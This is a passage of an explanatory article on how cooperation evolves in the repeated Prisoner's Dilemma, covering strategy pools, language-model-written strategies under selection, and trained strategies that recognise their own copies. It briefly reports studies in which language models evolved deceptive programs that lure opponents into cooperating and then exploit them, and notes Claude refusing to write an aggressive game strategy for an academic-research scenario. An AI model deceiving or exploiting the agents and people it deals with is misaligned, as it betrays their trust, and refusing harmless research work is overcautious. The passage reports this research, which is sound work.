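The pool of ALLD, TFT and ALLC spent most of its time at TFT, but Tkadlec and colleagues proved that with Generous TFT in place of TFT, a large population spends virtually all its time at ALLD when newcomers are extremely rare. Forgiveness gives ALLD a small advantage while reciprocators are few. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Generous TFT that forgives 10% of defections averages 0.9 against ALLD, which averages 1.4 in return. Generous TFT players earn more than defectors only once there are at least eight of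 them in a population of 100, or 61 in a population of 1,000. The chance of reaching that number by luck falls exponentially as the population size N grows, while the chance that ALLC takes over from Generous TFT by drift falls only as 1/N.

More frequent newcomers help, as in Nowak's larger populations, because reciprocators reach the critical number sooner and ALLC drifts in less easily.

ALLC enables the collapse of cooperation in this pool. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced it with a second copy of ALLD, the population cooperated at high levels at all sufficiently low mutation rates. Cooperation increased even though two of the three entries in the pool were now unconditional defectors.

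Boyd and Lorberbaum found that suitable mixtures of newcomers can upset both cooperative and defecting populations. But Tkadlec and colleagues found that frequent random newcomers upset defectors more than cooperators. A population can therefore spend most of its time cooperating even if no strategy lasts forever.

Nowak's simulations, with populations of 1,000 and 10,000, produced high levels of cooperation even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7% of the benefit. He obtained the same main findings when agents updated one at a time, as in a Moran process, instead of all at once. Selection could also be too strong for cooperation, because a population needs some chance events to escape from long periods of defection.

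### Which newcomers arrive

Newcomers also differ in how likely they are to appear in a given population. García and Traulsen studied the eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, and wrote each as three binary digits for its opening move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. With 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, ALLC is 000, TFT is 001, Suspicious TFT is 101 and ALLD is 111.

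When every strategy could mutate into every other with equal probability, TFT was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. When a mutation could change only one digit, with the same payoffs, strategies and total mutation rate, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection strength and the population cooperated less.

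Part of the explanation for the change is that TFT differs from ALLD in two digits, so it can no longer appear directly in a population of defectors. One remaining route goes through Suspicious TFT, which first has to take over by drift. TFT and ALLC differ in only one digit, so the drift towards unconditional cooperation is still a single step.

Other arrangements could change the result even more. When García and Traulsen swapped the codes of two strategies, a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates became the most common under strong selection. They consider such a swap arbitrary, whereas the original code follows from how the strategies work. But equal mutation rates are also an assumption about how agents find new strategies, and few real processes would satisfy it.

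Including every strategy of a certain kind, instead of a few famous ones, might correct a biased pool. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) shows that this may not be enough. One of its examples is a strategy that responds to the opponent's last two moves in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. A player using it always cooperates after two cooperative moves, cooperates with probability 0.85 after one defection, and always defects after two. Two such players earn 2 each, and no other strategy that uses only the opponent's last two moves can earn more against this one.

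Alternator can beat this strategy. Exactly one of Alternator's last two moves is always a defection, and its opponent responds by cooperating 85% of the time, so Alternator averages 0.85 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.05. A simulation limited to strategies that respond to the opponent could therefore produce a stable winner that a very simple outsider can beat.

LaPorte and colleagues propose two tests for a set of strategies. The set is best-reply-complete if every strategy in it has a best reply that is also in the set. It is payoff-complete if an opponent with any strategy, however complex, could switch to one in the set without changing either player's payoff. A set passes both tests if its strategies use information that is symmetric between the two players and that a player can update each round without recalling anything it has discarded.

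Memory-one strategies pass both tests because they use only the last move of each player. Strategies that depend only on how often the opponent cooperated in the last two rounds do not pass both. If the count is one and the opponent now defects, the new count is one if the opponent cooperated in the more recent of those two rounds and zero if it cooperated in the earlier one, but a player that stores only the count cannot tell which round it was.

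An earlier theorem by Levínský and colleagues, on which LaPorte and colleagues build, also guarantees that one of the best replies is deterministic. Adding the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, each with both possible opening moves, is therefore enough to ensure that a pool of memory-one strategies contains a best reply to each of its members. This would be an easy check on simulations like Chen and Fu's, since it adds at most 32 strategies.

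LaPorte and colleagues write that even with a complete set of strategies, the outcome of a simulation depends on the process that generates the newcomers. Against a memory-one resident, a newcomer that remembers two rounds can achieve no payoff that a memory-one newcomer could not. Yet a random draw from the larger memory-two set may produce a profitable reply more or less often than a draw from the memory-one set.

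## What happens when language models write the strategies

Newcomers can get their strategies from a language model instead of drawing four random probabilities or picking from a fixed list. The model's training data include decades of writing about Tit for Tat, and the strategy it proposes depends on how the user words the request. Since January 2025, several experiments have tested how such strategies fare under selection.

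The basic design comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). They had models write complete strategies because models that choose move by move can miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying their moves. With a written strategy, users can also inspect and test an agent's behaviour before they deploy it.

### From an attitude to a program

Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, using three styles of prompt.

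- **Default** describes the game and asks for a strategy with the given attitude.
- **Refine** starts from the Default result, asks the model to list criticisms of its own strategy, and then has it rewrite the strategy to address them.
- **Prose** describes a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, without any game-theoretic terms. The model writes a plan for that situation and then adapts it to the game.

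Each model wrote 25 strategies in plain English for each combination of attitude and prompt style, and ChatGPT-4o translated them all into Python. The Prose prompt did not hide the dilemma very well, since the models still produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies. One of the prompt's scenarios originally involved academic researchers who could share or hide their findings, but Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the setting was changed to commercial engineering.

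Matches last 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noise condition, each move has a 10% chance of flipping. Each of the 12 agents in the Moran process has an attitude instead of a single strategy. Before every match, the agent draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random. An agent's fitness is its total payoff from matches against all the others. The process copies agents in proportion to fitness and stops when all 12 have the same attitude.

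A population starts with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other two attitudes. If payoffs had no effect, each attitude would win in proportion to its starting share, so aggression would win 33% of runs from an even start and 67% from an aggressive majority.

### Which attitude takes over

Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per condition. Zúñiga Bolívar did the same for four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith* (August 2026). The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. Each range covers the three prompt styles.

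| Model | Even start | Even start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting share* | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19 | 16–28 | 35–66 | 59–63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16 | 15–37 | 36–50 | 41–61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23 | 24–29 | 12–59 | 60–64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24 | 20–40 | 24–65 | 61–77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27 | 31–36 | 36–62 | 63–70 |
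| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12 | 14–31 | 22–46 | 52–66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9–16 | 38–42 | 37–48 | 72–75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1–14 | 29–44 | 19–43 | 58–77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2–18 | 25–31 | 17–57 | 55–63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8–23 | 35–41 | 45–70 | 66–80 |

When all types started in equal shares and there was no noise, aggressive strategies always won a smaller share of runs than their share of the starting population. In the May study, cooperative endings were the most common in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral endings were the most common in the other two. An earlier version of that paper reported 9 of 12 because some of the strategy sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro were incomplete.

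This count makes the cooperative attitude look more successful than it is, because cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Default prompt, each won 49% of runs, and neutral came first by four runs out of 500. For the Chinese models, cooperative endings were the most common in 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 of 12 when a different model translated about a tenth of the strategies into code. All the changes were between cooperative and neutral, so the share of aggressive endings is more informative than this count.

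That share follows fairly directly from the payoffs. Treat cooperative and neutral agents as one type, and let γₖ be their average payoff divided by that of the aggressive agents when k of the 12 agents are aggressive. The chance that aggression takes over from i agents is then

φᵢ = (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γᵢ₋₁) / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₁₁)

If every γ is 1, the chance that aggression takes over when i agents start out aggressive is i/12. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Default prompt, both players earn about 1.24 per round if either is aggressive, and 3 otherwise. When four of the 12 agents are aggressive, they average 1.24 and the others 2.36, so γ₄ is 2.36/1.24, or about 1.9. The formula gives aggression a 2% chance of taking over if four agents start out aggressive and a 26% chance if eight do. In simulations, the figures were 2% and 24%. For Qwen3-Max, the formula gives 1% and 20%,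 and the simulations gave 1% and 19%.

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies were more stable once they were common. Under the Default prompt, they earned 1.81 against each other, while cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against them. With eight aggressive agents and four others, both groups average 1.94. Selection favours aggression when more than eight agents are aggressive and works against it when fewer are. This explains why aggression won 66% of the runs that started with this mix, almost exactly its two-thirds starting share.

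The evidence is weak for Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion in May that the model's provider was the strongest correlate of the outcome. In the main comparison, which used the Default prompt and an even start without noise, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended in aggression in 14% of runs and the other three models in 2% each. These were the only significant differences, and one of the other three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from the same company. The prompt style mattered at least as much. When runs started with an aggressive majority, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in aggression in 12% of them with the Default prompt and 59% with Refine.

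The significance tests also account only for randomness in the Moran process, because each model wrote a single set of strategies. Retranslating eight of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 75 strategies raised its aggressive endings from 9% to 13%, so a whole new set could produce a larger change.

None of the ten models is among the strongest of December 2026, so extrapolating to those would be risky. Under the Default prompt from an even start, aggressive endings fell from 14% with ChatGPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini, but barely changed between the two Claude models. Cooperation varies even more when models choose their moves directly, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the games Affonso (2026) tested.

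### What self-critique changes

Willis and colleagues warned that the Refine prompt could be dangerous because it improved aggressive strategies without noticeably affecting the others. Zúñiga Bolívar divides the average payoff of aggressive strategies against all three attitudes by that of cooperative strategies. Self-critique raised this ratio for all eight newer models. Qwen3-Max had the largest increase, from 0.43 to 0.82, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.91.

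The main reason is that the rewritten aggressive strategies cooperate more. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player's average lead per round is five times the difference between the two players' cooperation rates. Opponents that retaliate keep this difference small, so an aggressive strategy cannot gain much by exploiting them. It can gain much more by replacing mutual defection, which earns the two players a combined 2 points per round, with mutual cooperation, which earns them 6. Having a model criticise its own aggressive plan for a 1,000-round match could plausibly lead it to make this change.

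ChatGPT-4o's results fit this explanation. After self-critique, its aggressive strategies' payoff against cooperative ones rose from 2.09 to 2.57. The cooperative strategies' payoff rose more, from 1.55 to 2.53, so the aggressive strategies' lead shrank from 0.54 to 0.04.

When the two attitudes earn similar payoffs, selection between them is weak and the starting shares matter more. This is why Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive endings became about five times as common under Refine. But those endings were also far less harmful. Two of its aggressive strategies earned 1.00 each per round under the Default prompt and 2.43 under Refine. If all other endings yield about 3, the expected payoff for a population that starts with an aggressive majority falls only slightly, from 2.76 under Default to 2.66 under Refine.

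The warning fits Gemini 2.5 Flash better. Its aggressive strategies had no real lead over cooperative ones under the Default prompt, but after self-critique they earned 2.29 while their cooperative opponents earned 1.47. Against each other, they still earned only 1.49. Populations that started with an aggressive majority ended aggressive 56% of the time, up from 24%, and the expected payoff fell from about 2.6 to at most 2.15. Self-critique can therefore make aggressive strategies either more cooperative or more exploitative, and the ratio of average payoffs rises in both cases.

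### What noise does to selection

Noise made aggressive endings more common in nearly every condition. With an aggressive majority, 52–77% of runs in the May study ended in aggression. The paper states that only two of the 12 combinations exceeded the starting share of 67%, but its table contains three: 77% and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The average over the 12 combinations was 64.5%, and from an even start it was 29%, both slightly below their respective starting shares. Noise mostly removed aggression's disadvantage but, for the most part, did not give it an advantage. The outcome was close to a lottery in which each attitude's chance is its starting share.

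Noise seems to have favored aggressive strategies mainly by lowering what cooperative strategies earned from each other. With ChatGPT-4o and the Default prompt, that payoff fell from 3.00 to 2.62, while what aggressive strategies earned against cooperative ones rose only from 2.09 to 2.17. Willis and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that noise masks aggression because a player can no longer tell whether a defection was deliberate and may hesitate to retaliate. The payoff between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies fell from 2.99 to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two TFT players average under noise. Two ALLC players would still earn 2.89 at this noise level, so most of the loss came from how the strategies reacted to mistakes rather than from the mistakes themselves.

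In a few cases, selection favoured aggression. With noise, the Default prompt and an even start, 42% of runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 44% with Qwen3-Max ended in aggression, well above 33%. Zúñiga Bolívar describes Qwen3-Max as resistant to aggressive takeover, which is true only without noise. When its runs started with an aggressive majority under the Default prompt, adding noise raised the share that ended in aggression from 19% to 77%. The models wrote separate strategies for noisy matches, and these may have been more forgiving, which would help unconditional defectors.

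### How the attitudes relate to good, bad and ugly

The three attitudes (cooperative, aggressive and neutral) describe what the user asked for. They do not correspond one-to-one to Chen and Fu's good, bad and ugly types, which describe how a strategy treats ALLC, because the neutral strategies do not fit the ugly type.

Under the Default prompt without noise, most models' neutral strategies cooperate with each other and with cooperative strategies in practically every round. When two players both cooperate throughout a match, each sees the same moves it would see from ALLC, so a program that uses no randomness would also cooperate with ALLC for the whole match. Nearly all of these cooperative and neutral strategies must therefore be good, at least over 1,000 rounds. GPT-5.4 Mini is a partial exception. Its neutral strategies cooperate with each other in 88% of rounds and with cooperative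 strategies in 94%, which is consistent with one or two of the 25 programs defecting most of the time.

The good strategies are not copies of ALLC, however. Qwen3-Max's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated in 0.1% of rounds, or one round in 1,000, against its aggressive strategies, which never cooperated. They evidently opened with cooperation and then defected for the rest of the match, as TFT and Grim would. If even one of the 25 had been ALLC, the average would have been at least 4%.

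Aggressive strategies are harder to classify. Against cooperative strategies, the aggressive strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in just under 30% of rounds, and those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63%. Strategies that cooperated this little against ALLC, which always cooperates, would clearly be ugly. But these opponents retaliated, so a low cooperation rate may reflect mutual retaliation rather than steady exploitation.

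The published figures are also enough to calculate how often both players cooperated in the same round. If the aggressive strategy cooperates in a share x of rounds and earns an average of u per round, and its opponent cooperates in a share y, both cooperate in a share 1 + 4y − x − u. The table applies this formula to the Default prompt without noise.

| Model | Aggressive strategy cooperates | Cooperative opponent cooperates | Both cooperate in the same round |
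|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 8.8% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.1% | 37.1% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.3% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 29.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.0% | 33.4% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 63.0% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies and their cooperative opponents almost never cooperated in the same round (CC). A memory-one strategy's type depends on its chances of cooperating after CC and after DC, so these matches cannot show what the aggressive strategies would do against ALLC.

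Claude's 30% cooperation rate against TFT-like opponents is compatible with a set that contains no ugly strategies. Suspicious TFT takes turns with TFT at defecting but cooperates with ALLC from the second round on, so it is good. A variant that also defects after mutual cooperation plays the same way against TFT but cooperates with ALLC only every second round, so it is ugly. ALLD ends up in mutual defection with TFT and is bad. If about 60% of the aggressive strategies behaved like Suspicious TFT or its variant and 40% like ALLD, they would reproduce Claude's figures against TFT-like opponents: 30% cooperation on each side, no mutual cooperation and a payoff of about 1.9. They would also never cooperate with each other, which again matches the data.

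Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies are the most likely to be bad. They opened with defection and kept defecting even after the opponent had cooperated in the first round. A memory-one strategy that did this would be bad, but model-written programs can be more complicated. Some in the first study search for patterns in the opponent's moves, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's often compare the two players' running totals. Such a program might change its behaviour after a long series of cooperative moves.

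Running each program against ALLC would settle most of these questions, and both Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar have released their programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did something similar with 239 published strategies. They ran each one against ALLC for ten rounds, recorded whether it cooperated in every round, and asked language models to predict the result from the code alone. The best model was right 88% of the time, although models did worse on programs that use randomness.

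However, ten rounds are too few to establish a strategy's type. Suspicious TFT is good in the long run but would fail the test because it defects in the first round. The test would also pass a bad strategy that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects forever.

### How this differs from selection with rare newcomers

Chen and Fu's population never settles permanently, because new strategies keep arriving. In the experiments with attitudes, no newcomers arrive, so an attitude that dies out cannot return. The results therefore show which attitude wins from a given starting mixture, not how much time a population would spend with each one.

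For some models, occasional newcomers would make aggression even rarer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's payoffs under the Default prompt, one aggressive newcomer would have a 0.1% chance of taking over a population of 11 other agents, compared with 8.3% for a neutral mutation. One non-aggressive newcomer would have a 21% chance of taking over an aggressive population. If newcomers were rare and equally likely to have each attitude, the population would be aggressive only about 0.3% of the time.

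This calculation leaves out drift towards ALLC, the main threat to cooperation in the earlier models. An attitude cannot drift this way because its agents draw from the same 25 programs in every match, however well each program performs. Willis and colleagues chose this design to study the typical behaviour that a prompt produces, not competition among the programs in a set. If agents kept and copied individual programs, more lenient ones could spread among cooperative agents with no loss of payoff until defectors appeared.

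How serious this would be depends on which strategies the model writes. Under the Default prompt, Qwen3-Max's cooperative set contained no unconditional cooperators (ALLC), which removes one of the easiest routes back to defection. But strategies that forgive too readily could also let defection return, and the prompts that mention noise may well produce them.

The small population also makes the outcome depend heavily on chance. Selection at each step is stronger than in Chen and Fu's example, because an agent that earns 1.9 times as much is 1.9 times as likely to reproduce, while with β = 0.1 the same payoff gap would make it only 1.12 times as likely. But the population can move from one attitude to another in only a few steps, so chance can easily determine the result. With 100 agents and the same payoffs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies would take over from a two-thirds majority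 in far fewer than 1% of runs, instead of about a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined aggressive strategies would do so in only a few percent of runs, instead of 59%.

Larger groups do not always help cooperation, however. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups ended up mostly selfish when 512 simulated users imitated users with higher payoffs in many-player games.

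Finally, every population contained strategies from only one model. In a shared deployment, one model's aggressive strategies would also meet cooperative strategies written by other models, which might be easier or harder to exploit. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves such mixed populations to future work, but they could change the results considerably because the payoffs between cooperative and aggressive strategies vary widely from model to model.

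### Strategies that models revise over generations

In all these populations, the models write their strategies before selection begins and get no feedback on how the strategies perform. Other experiments let the model learn from the results and write improved versions, so it also determines which new strategies enter the population later.

In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, language models write Python programs, analyze their tournament results, and revise the programs against a changing "Hall of Fame" of opponents. Across five models, this produced cooperative programs that outperformed standard reciprocal strategies. It also produced deceptive programs, which disguise themselves, induce the opponent to cooperate, and then exploit it. Such a program could look good in a short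 match with ALLC and turn out to be bad in a long one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents based on Kimi K2 each write a program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents then read each other's programs and wrote new ones, ten times in all. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs could also analyse the opponent's code during the match, but over time the agents wrote simpler programs, mostly replacing this analysis with variants of TFT, which respond only to the opponent's moves.

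This simplification depended on the game. In a second game, where players move around a grid to collect coins, the programs became more complex for most of the experiment. Kimi K2's training data probably included many descriptions of TFT, but no equally well-known solution for the coin game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which instructions would survive selection by using the average payoffs between the three kinds of agent in a model of an infinitely large population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive kinds were each stable once common, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. In the coin game, agents that simply maximized their payoff always took over. Models that revise their strategies therefore do not reliably end up cooperating, even when they could use simple reciprocity.

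Revision also makes newcomers depend on the strategies already in play. From the second program on, all but about 10% of the programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one, whereas Chen and Fu's newcomers are equally likely to have any strategy in the pool, whatever the residents play. A model that can read the residents' code might find a way to exploit ALLC immediately, without waiting for ALLD to appear by chance, and might also find a way out of mutual defection sooner. Directed revision could therefore shorten both the cooperative and the uncooperative phases of the cycle, but the experiments so far do not show which effect is larger.

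It is also hard to tell whether changes over generations come from selection or from the model's tendencies when writing strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents play a repeated donation game for ten generations. The higher-scoring half of each generation survives and advises new agents, which then write their own strategies. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. But if a model tends to make strategies more cooperative when it rewrites them, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out.

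The market study therefore adds a neutral condition without selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) similarly has a model modify programs repeatedly without selection, to see whether they drift towards forms common in its training data. The same control would be useful for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If repeated rewriting alone turned most programs into TFT, the success of TFT among model-written strategies would be evidence about the model and not about selection.

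## Trained strategies that recognise their own copies

Knight and colleagues trained strategies for the process that copies them, which none of the language models in these experiments did. They used much simpler programs, training three finite automata to take over populations in a Moran process. Two of the three developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other. These two settle into cooperation with their copies and with almost no other strategies.

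### Training for payoff and training for takeover

Most of the other trained strategies in the study came from an earlier project by Harper and colleagues, which trained programs to score well in tournaments. The programs included finite automata, small neural networks, and lookup tables that choose a move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. An evolutionary algorithm changed the programs at random, combined parts of the best ones, and kept the versions with the highest average score against a large collection of opponents. In a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches, trained strategies took the top 11 places, and the best of them never defected first. The winner, a lookup table, averaged 2.96 points per round but beat only about 48 of its 175 opponents, while ALLD beat about 162 and did not make the top 15.

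Knight and colleagues then ran a Moran process for each of the 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14 agents. An agent's fitness was its total payoff from 200-round matches against all the others. No new strategies entered during a run, and they ran each starting mixture 1,000 times. The table shows averages over all opponents in populations of 14, where a neutral newcomer takes over the population 7.1% of the time.

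| Strategy | Origin | Takes over as a single newcomer | Loses to a single newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 | trained for payoff | 21.0% | over 4.2% |
| PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | trained for payoff | 20.4% | over 4.2% |
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | trained for payoff | 20.1% | over 4.2% |
| TF3 | trained for takeover | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| Collective Strategy | designed by hand | under 18.5% | 0.2% |
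| TF1 | trained for takeover | under 18.5% | 0.3% |
| TF2 | trained for takeover | under 18.5% | 0.5% |

The best invaders are strategies that Harper and colleagues trained for total payoff, while the three strategies that best resist invasion all use a handshake. A single newcomer plays only against other strategies, so it needs high payoffs from them, and an unprovoked defection during a handshake usually makes those harder to get. Residents mostly play against copies of themselves, so they lose little by defecting against other strategies.

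Results for two agents are a poor guide to results in larger populations. ALLD ranked second of the 164 strategies with two agents, but 101st as an invader with 14. The most successful extortionate strategy fell from 16th to 145th. Collective Strategy resisted invasion best at every population size.

Knight and colleagues conclude that the training objective caused the handshakes. They trained TF1, TF2 and TF3 in populations that began with half copies and half opponents, so treating copies well mattered from the start. But TF3 had the same objective and developed no handshake. It trained in a population of eight with 1% noise, while TF1 and TF2 trained without noise in populations of 12 and 10. With only three programs, it is hard to tell whether noise, population size or luck made the difference. An attempt to evolve a strategy like Collective Strategy gives their conclusion some further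 support, since it produced a lookup table with its own handshake.

### How a handshake works

Collective Strategy cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. From the third round on, it cooperates only if the opponent made the same two opening moves, and it defects permanently if the opponent defects again.

| Opponent | Collective Strategy plays | Opponent plays | Average payoffs over 200 rounds |
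|---|---|---|---|
| a copy | C D C C C … | C D C C C … | 2.99 and 2.99 |
| TFT | C D D D D … | C C D D D … | 1.03 and 1.01 |
| ALLC | C D D D D … | C C C C C … | 4.99 and 0.02 |

Two copies that recognise each other by both defecting once lose only 2 points each out of a possible 600. TF1, which opens with CCD, loses the same amount, and TF2, which opens with CDD, loses 4 points. A handshake needs at least one defection, since every nice strategy would pass a test made up only of cooperation. Defecting in the first round is risky because some strategies punish it severely.

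Against some newcomers, a handshake protects a population no better than TFT would. With 14 agents and the payoffs in the table, a single TFT player takes over a population of Collective Strategy players with probability 0.47%, and a single Collective Strategy player takes over a population of TFT players with probability 0.51%. Each strategy is therefore hard to displace once it is common.

The handshake helps mainly by keeping out neutral newcomers. ALLC and the other nice strategies that can drift into a TFT population fail Collective Strategy's handshake and earn far less than the residents. Neutral newcomers were common in this pool. A resident population of Grim, which is nice but has no handshake that involves a defection, did no better than neutral against at least half of its opponents.

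Another strategy in the study, Handshake, also opens with C and D, but then cooperates forever with anyone who opened the same way. It earns exactly what Collective Strategy earns in any mixture of the two, so it can still replace Collective Strategy by random drift. A newcomer that opens with C and D and then defects can exploit Handshake, and Handshake's worst opponent in the study took over from a single newcomer in about 49% of runs. This indirect invasion is like the one from TFT through ALLC to ALLD, but it probably takes longer to begin because few strategies in an ordinary pool open with C and D.

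A strategy with a handshake can also take over a population of defectors. Against ALLD, Collective Strategy loses only the first round, as TFT does. In the same setting of 14 agents, a single Collective Strategy agent takes over an ALLD population with probability 21%, three times the chance for a neutral mutant.

### Bad or ugly, but cooperative among copies

Against Collective Strategy, ALLC earns 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, so Collective Strategy is bad. The published state tables of TF1 and TF2 show that both are ugly. Against ALLC, TF1 repeats CCDCDD, so it cooperates half the time and ALLC averages 1.5 points per round. TF2 settles into a cycle in which it cooperates in three rounds out of five, and ALLC averages 1.8. TF3 always cooperates with ALLC, so it is good.

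Yet a population of any of the four cooperates almost all the time. Two copies of Collective Strategy cooperate in 199 of 200 rounds. If a simulation like Chen and Fu's included Collective Strategy, the time the population spent using it would count towards the share of bad strategies, even though the players would earn nearly the full reward for mutual cooperation. Their 25 strategies could not include it, because memory-one strategies use only the previous round and Collective Strategy depends on how the match began.

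This cooperation does not extend to other types. When Collective Strategy meets TF1, each fails the other's test, and both defect in every round from the fifth on. In a population with seven agents of each type, the average payoff is about 1.9, compared with 2.99 once either type has taken over. When newcomers are rare, the population is almost never mixed, so the long-run abundances do not reflect this loss. A shared deployment, however, might stay mixed for years.

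### Recognition when players make mistakes

Noise easily breaks simple handshakes. At 1% noise, the four opening moves of two Collective Strategy players all come out as intended 96% of the time, but the first accidental defection after that ends cooperation for good. Over 200 rounds, two copies would each average about 1.5 points per round. Knight and colleagues ran their comparison without noise and suggest that handshakes might do worse with noise.

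Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, had already built a strategy that recognises its copies despite noise. Their "information player" spends its first ten rounds with each opponent choosing the moves that reveal most about the opponent's four memory-one probabilities. Because a copy would choose its moves by the same rule, the player compares the opponent's moves with those it would have made and calculates whether noise could explain the differences. After ten rounds at 5% noise, it could correctly identify as non-copies 98% of the opponents that were hardest to tell apart from copies, while mistaking 10% of real copies for other strategies.

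After that, it cooperates with copies and chooses whatever reply to the others gives its own type the largest payoff advantage. The best reply depends on how common its type is. Suppose that a large population contains a share f of information players and that the rest play TFT, with no noise. If the information players defect against TFT, both sides earn 1 from those matches instead of 3, and the information players' advantage is

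[3f + (1 − f)] − [f + 3(1 − f)] = 2(2f − 1)

This is negative when f is below one half and positive when it is above. Information players should therefore cooperate with TFT while they are a minority, which makes them neutral, and defect once they become a majority. At 60% of the population they earn 0.4 more per round than TFT, and at 90% they earn 1.6 more.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a donation game with populations of 100, 5% noise and strong selection. A single information player took over a population of ALLC in 58% of runs, TFT in 44%, ALLD in 5.5% and WSLS in 2%, all above the 1% expected under neutral drift. None of the six memory-one strategies they tested ever took over a population of information players, in at least 10,000 runs each. This result covers only those six strategies. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) note that a newcomer might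 succeed by imitating the information player's opening, and that in a very small population the information player could lose too much payoff during the learning phase.

In the simulations, every agent also had a permanent identity number, and the other agents were notified whenever a newcomer replaced someone. Agents in a shared deployment may lack this information. If an opponent can return under a new name, an information player has to repeat its ten rounds.

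The information player soon learns to exploit ALLC, so it is close to bad in Chen and Fu's sense. But its treatment of other strategies changes with the composition of the population, so it can't be determined from a single match.

### Meeting copies more often than chance

Assortment changes how often agents meet their own type, unlike a handshake, which changes how they treat it. *Repeated games with partner choice* measures assortment, r, as the probability that an agent of type A meets another A, minus the probability that an agent of type B meets an A. r is 0 with random matching and 1 if agents meet only their own type.

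Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, combine r with reciprocity in a donation game with benefit b and cost c. They write w for the probability that a player knows its opponent's strategy. Their TFT cooperates with strangers and with known cooperators. It can resist ALLD if

b − c > (1 − r)(1 − w)b

and it can invade a population of ALLD if

r(b − c) > (1 − r)(1 − w)c

In the second condition, the left side is what a rare TFT player gains from meeting its own kind, and the right side is what it loses to defectors it does not yet know. Without assortment, the left side is zero and TFT cannot invade a large population unless it knows everyone in advance. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.1, TFT can invade if w exceeds 0.78. If a player learns its opponent's strategy in the first round, matches must therefore last more than 4.5 rounds on average. At r = 0.2, the threshold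 falls to two rounds. Above r = 1/3, even ALLC can invade without any repetition.

In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) let any finite automaton arise by mutation, as in the simulations of indirect invasions. With reciprocity alone, defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation. Adding a small amount of assortment led to high levels of cooperation.

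The two indirect invasions from the section on strategy pools help explain why. One leads from TFT through ALLC to ALLD, the other from ALLD through Suspicious TFT to a strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying. With the same payoffs and match length as before, but with newcomers meeting their own type with an extra probability r, the required shares become:

| Assortment r | ALLC needed before ALLD can invade | Suspicious TFT needed before the cooperative strategy can invade |
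|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 26% |
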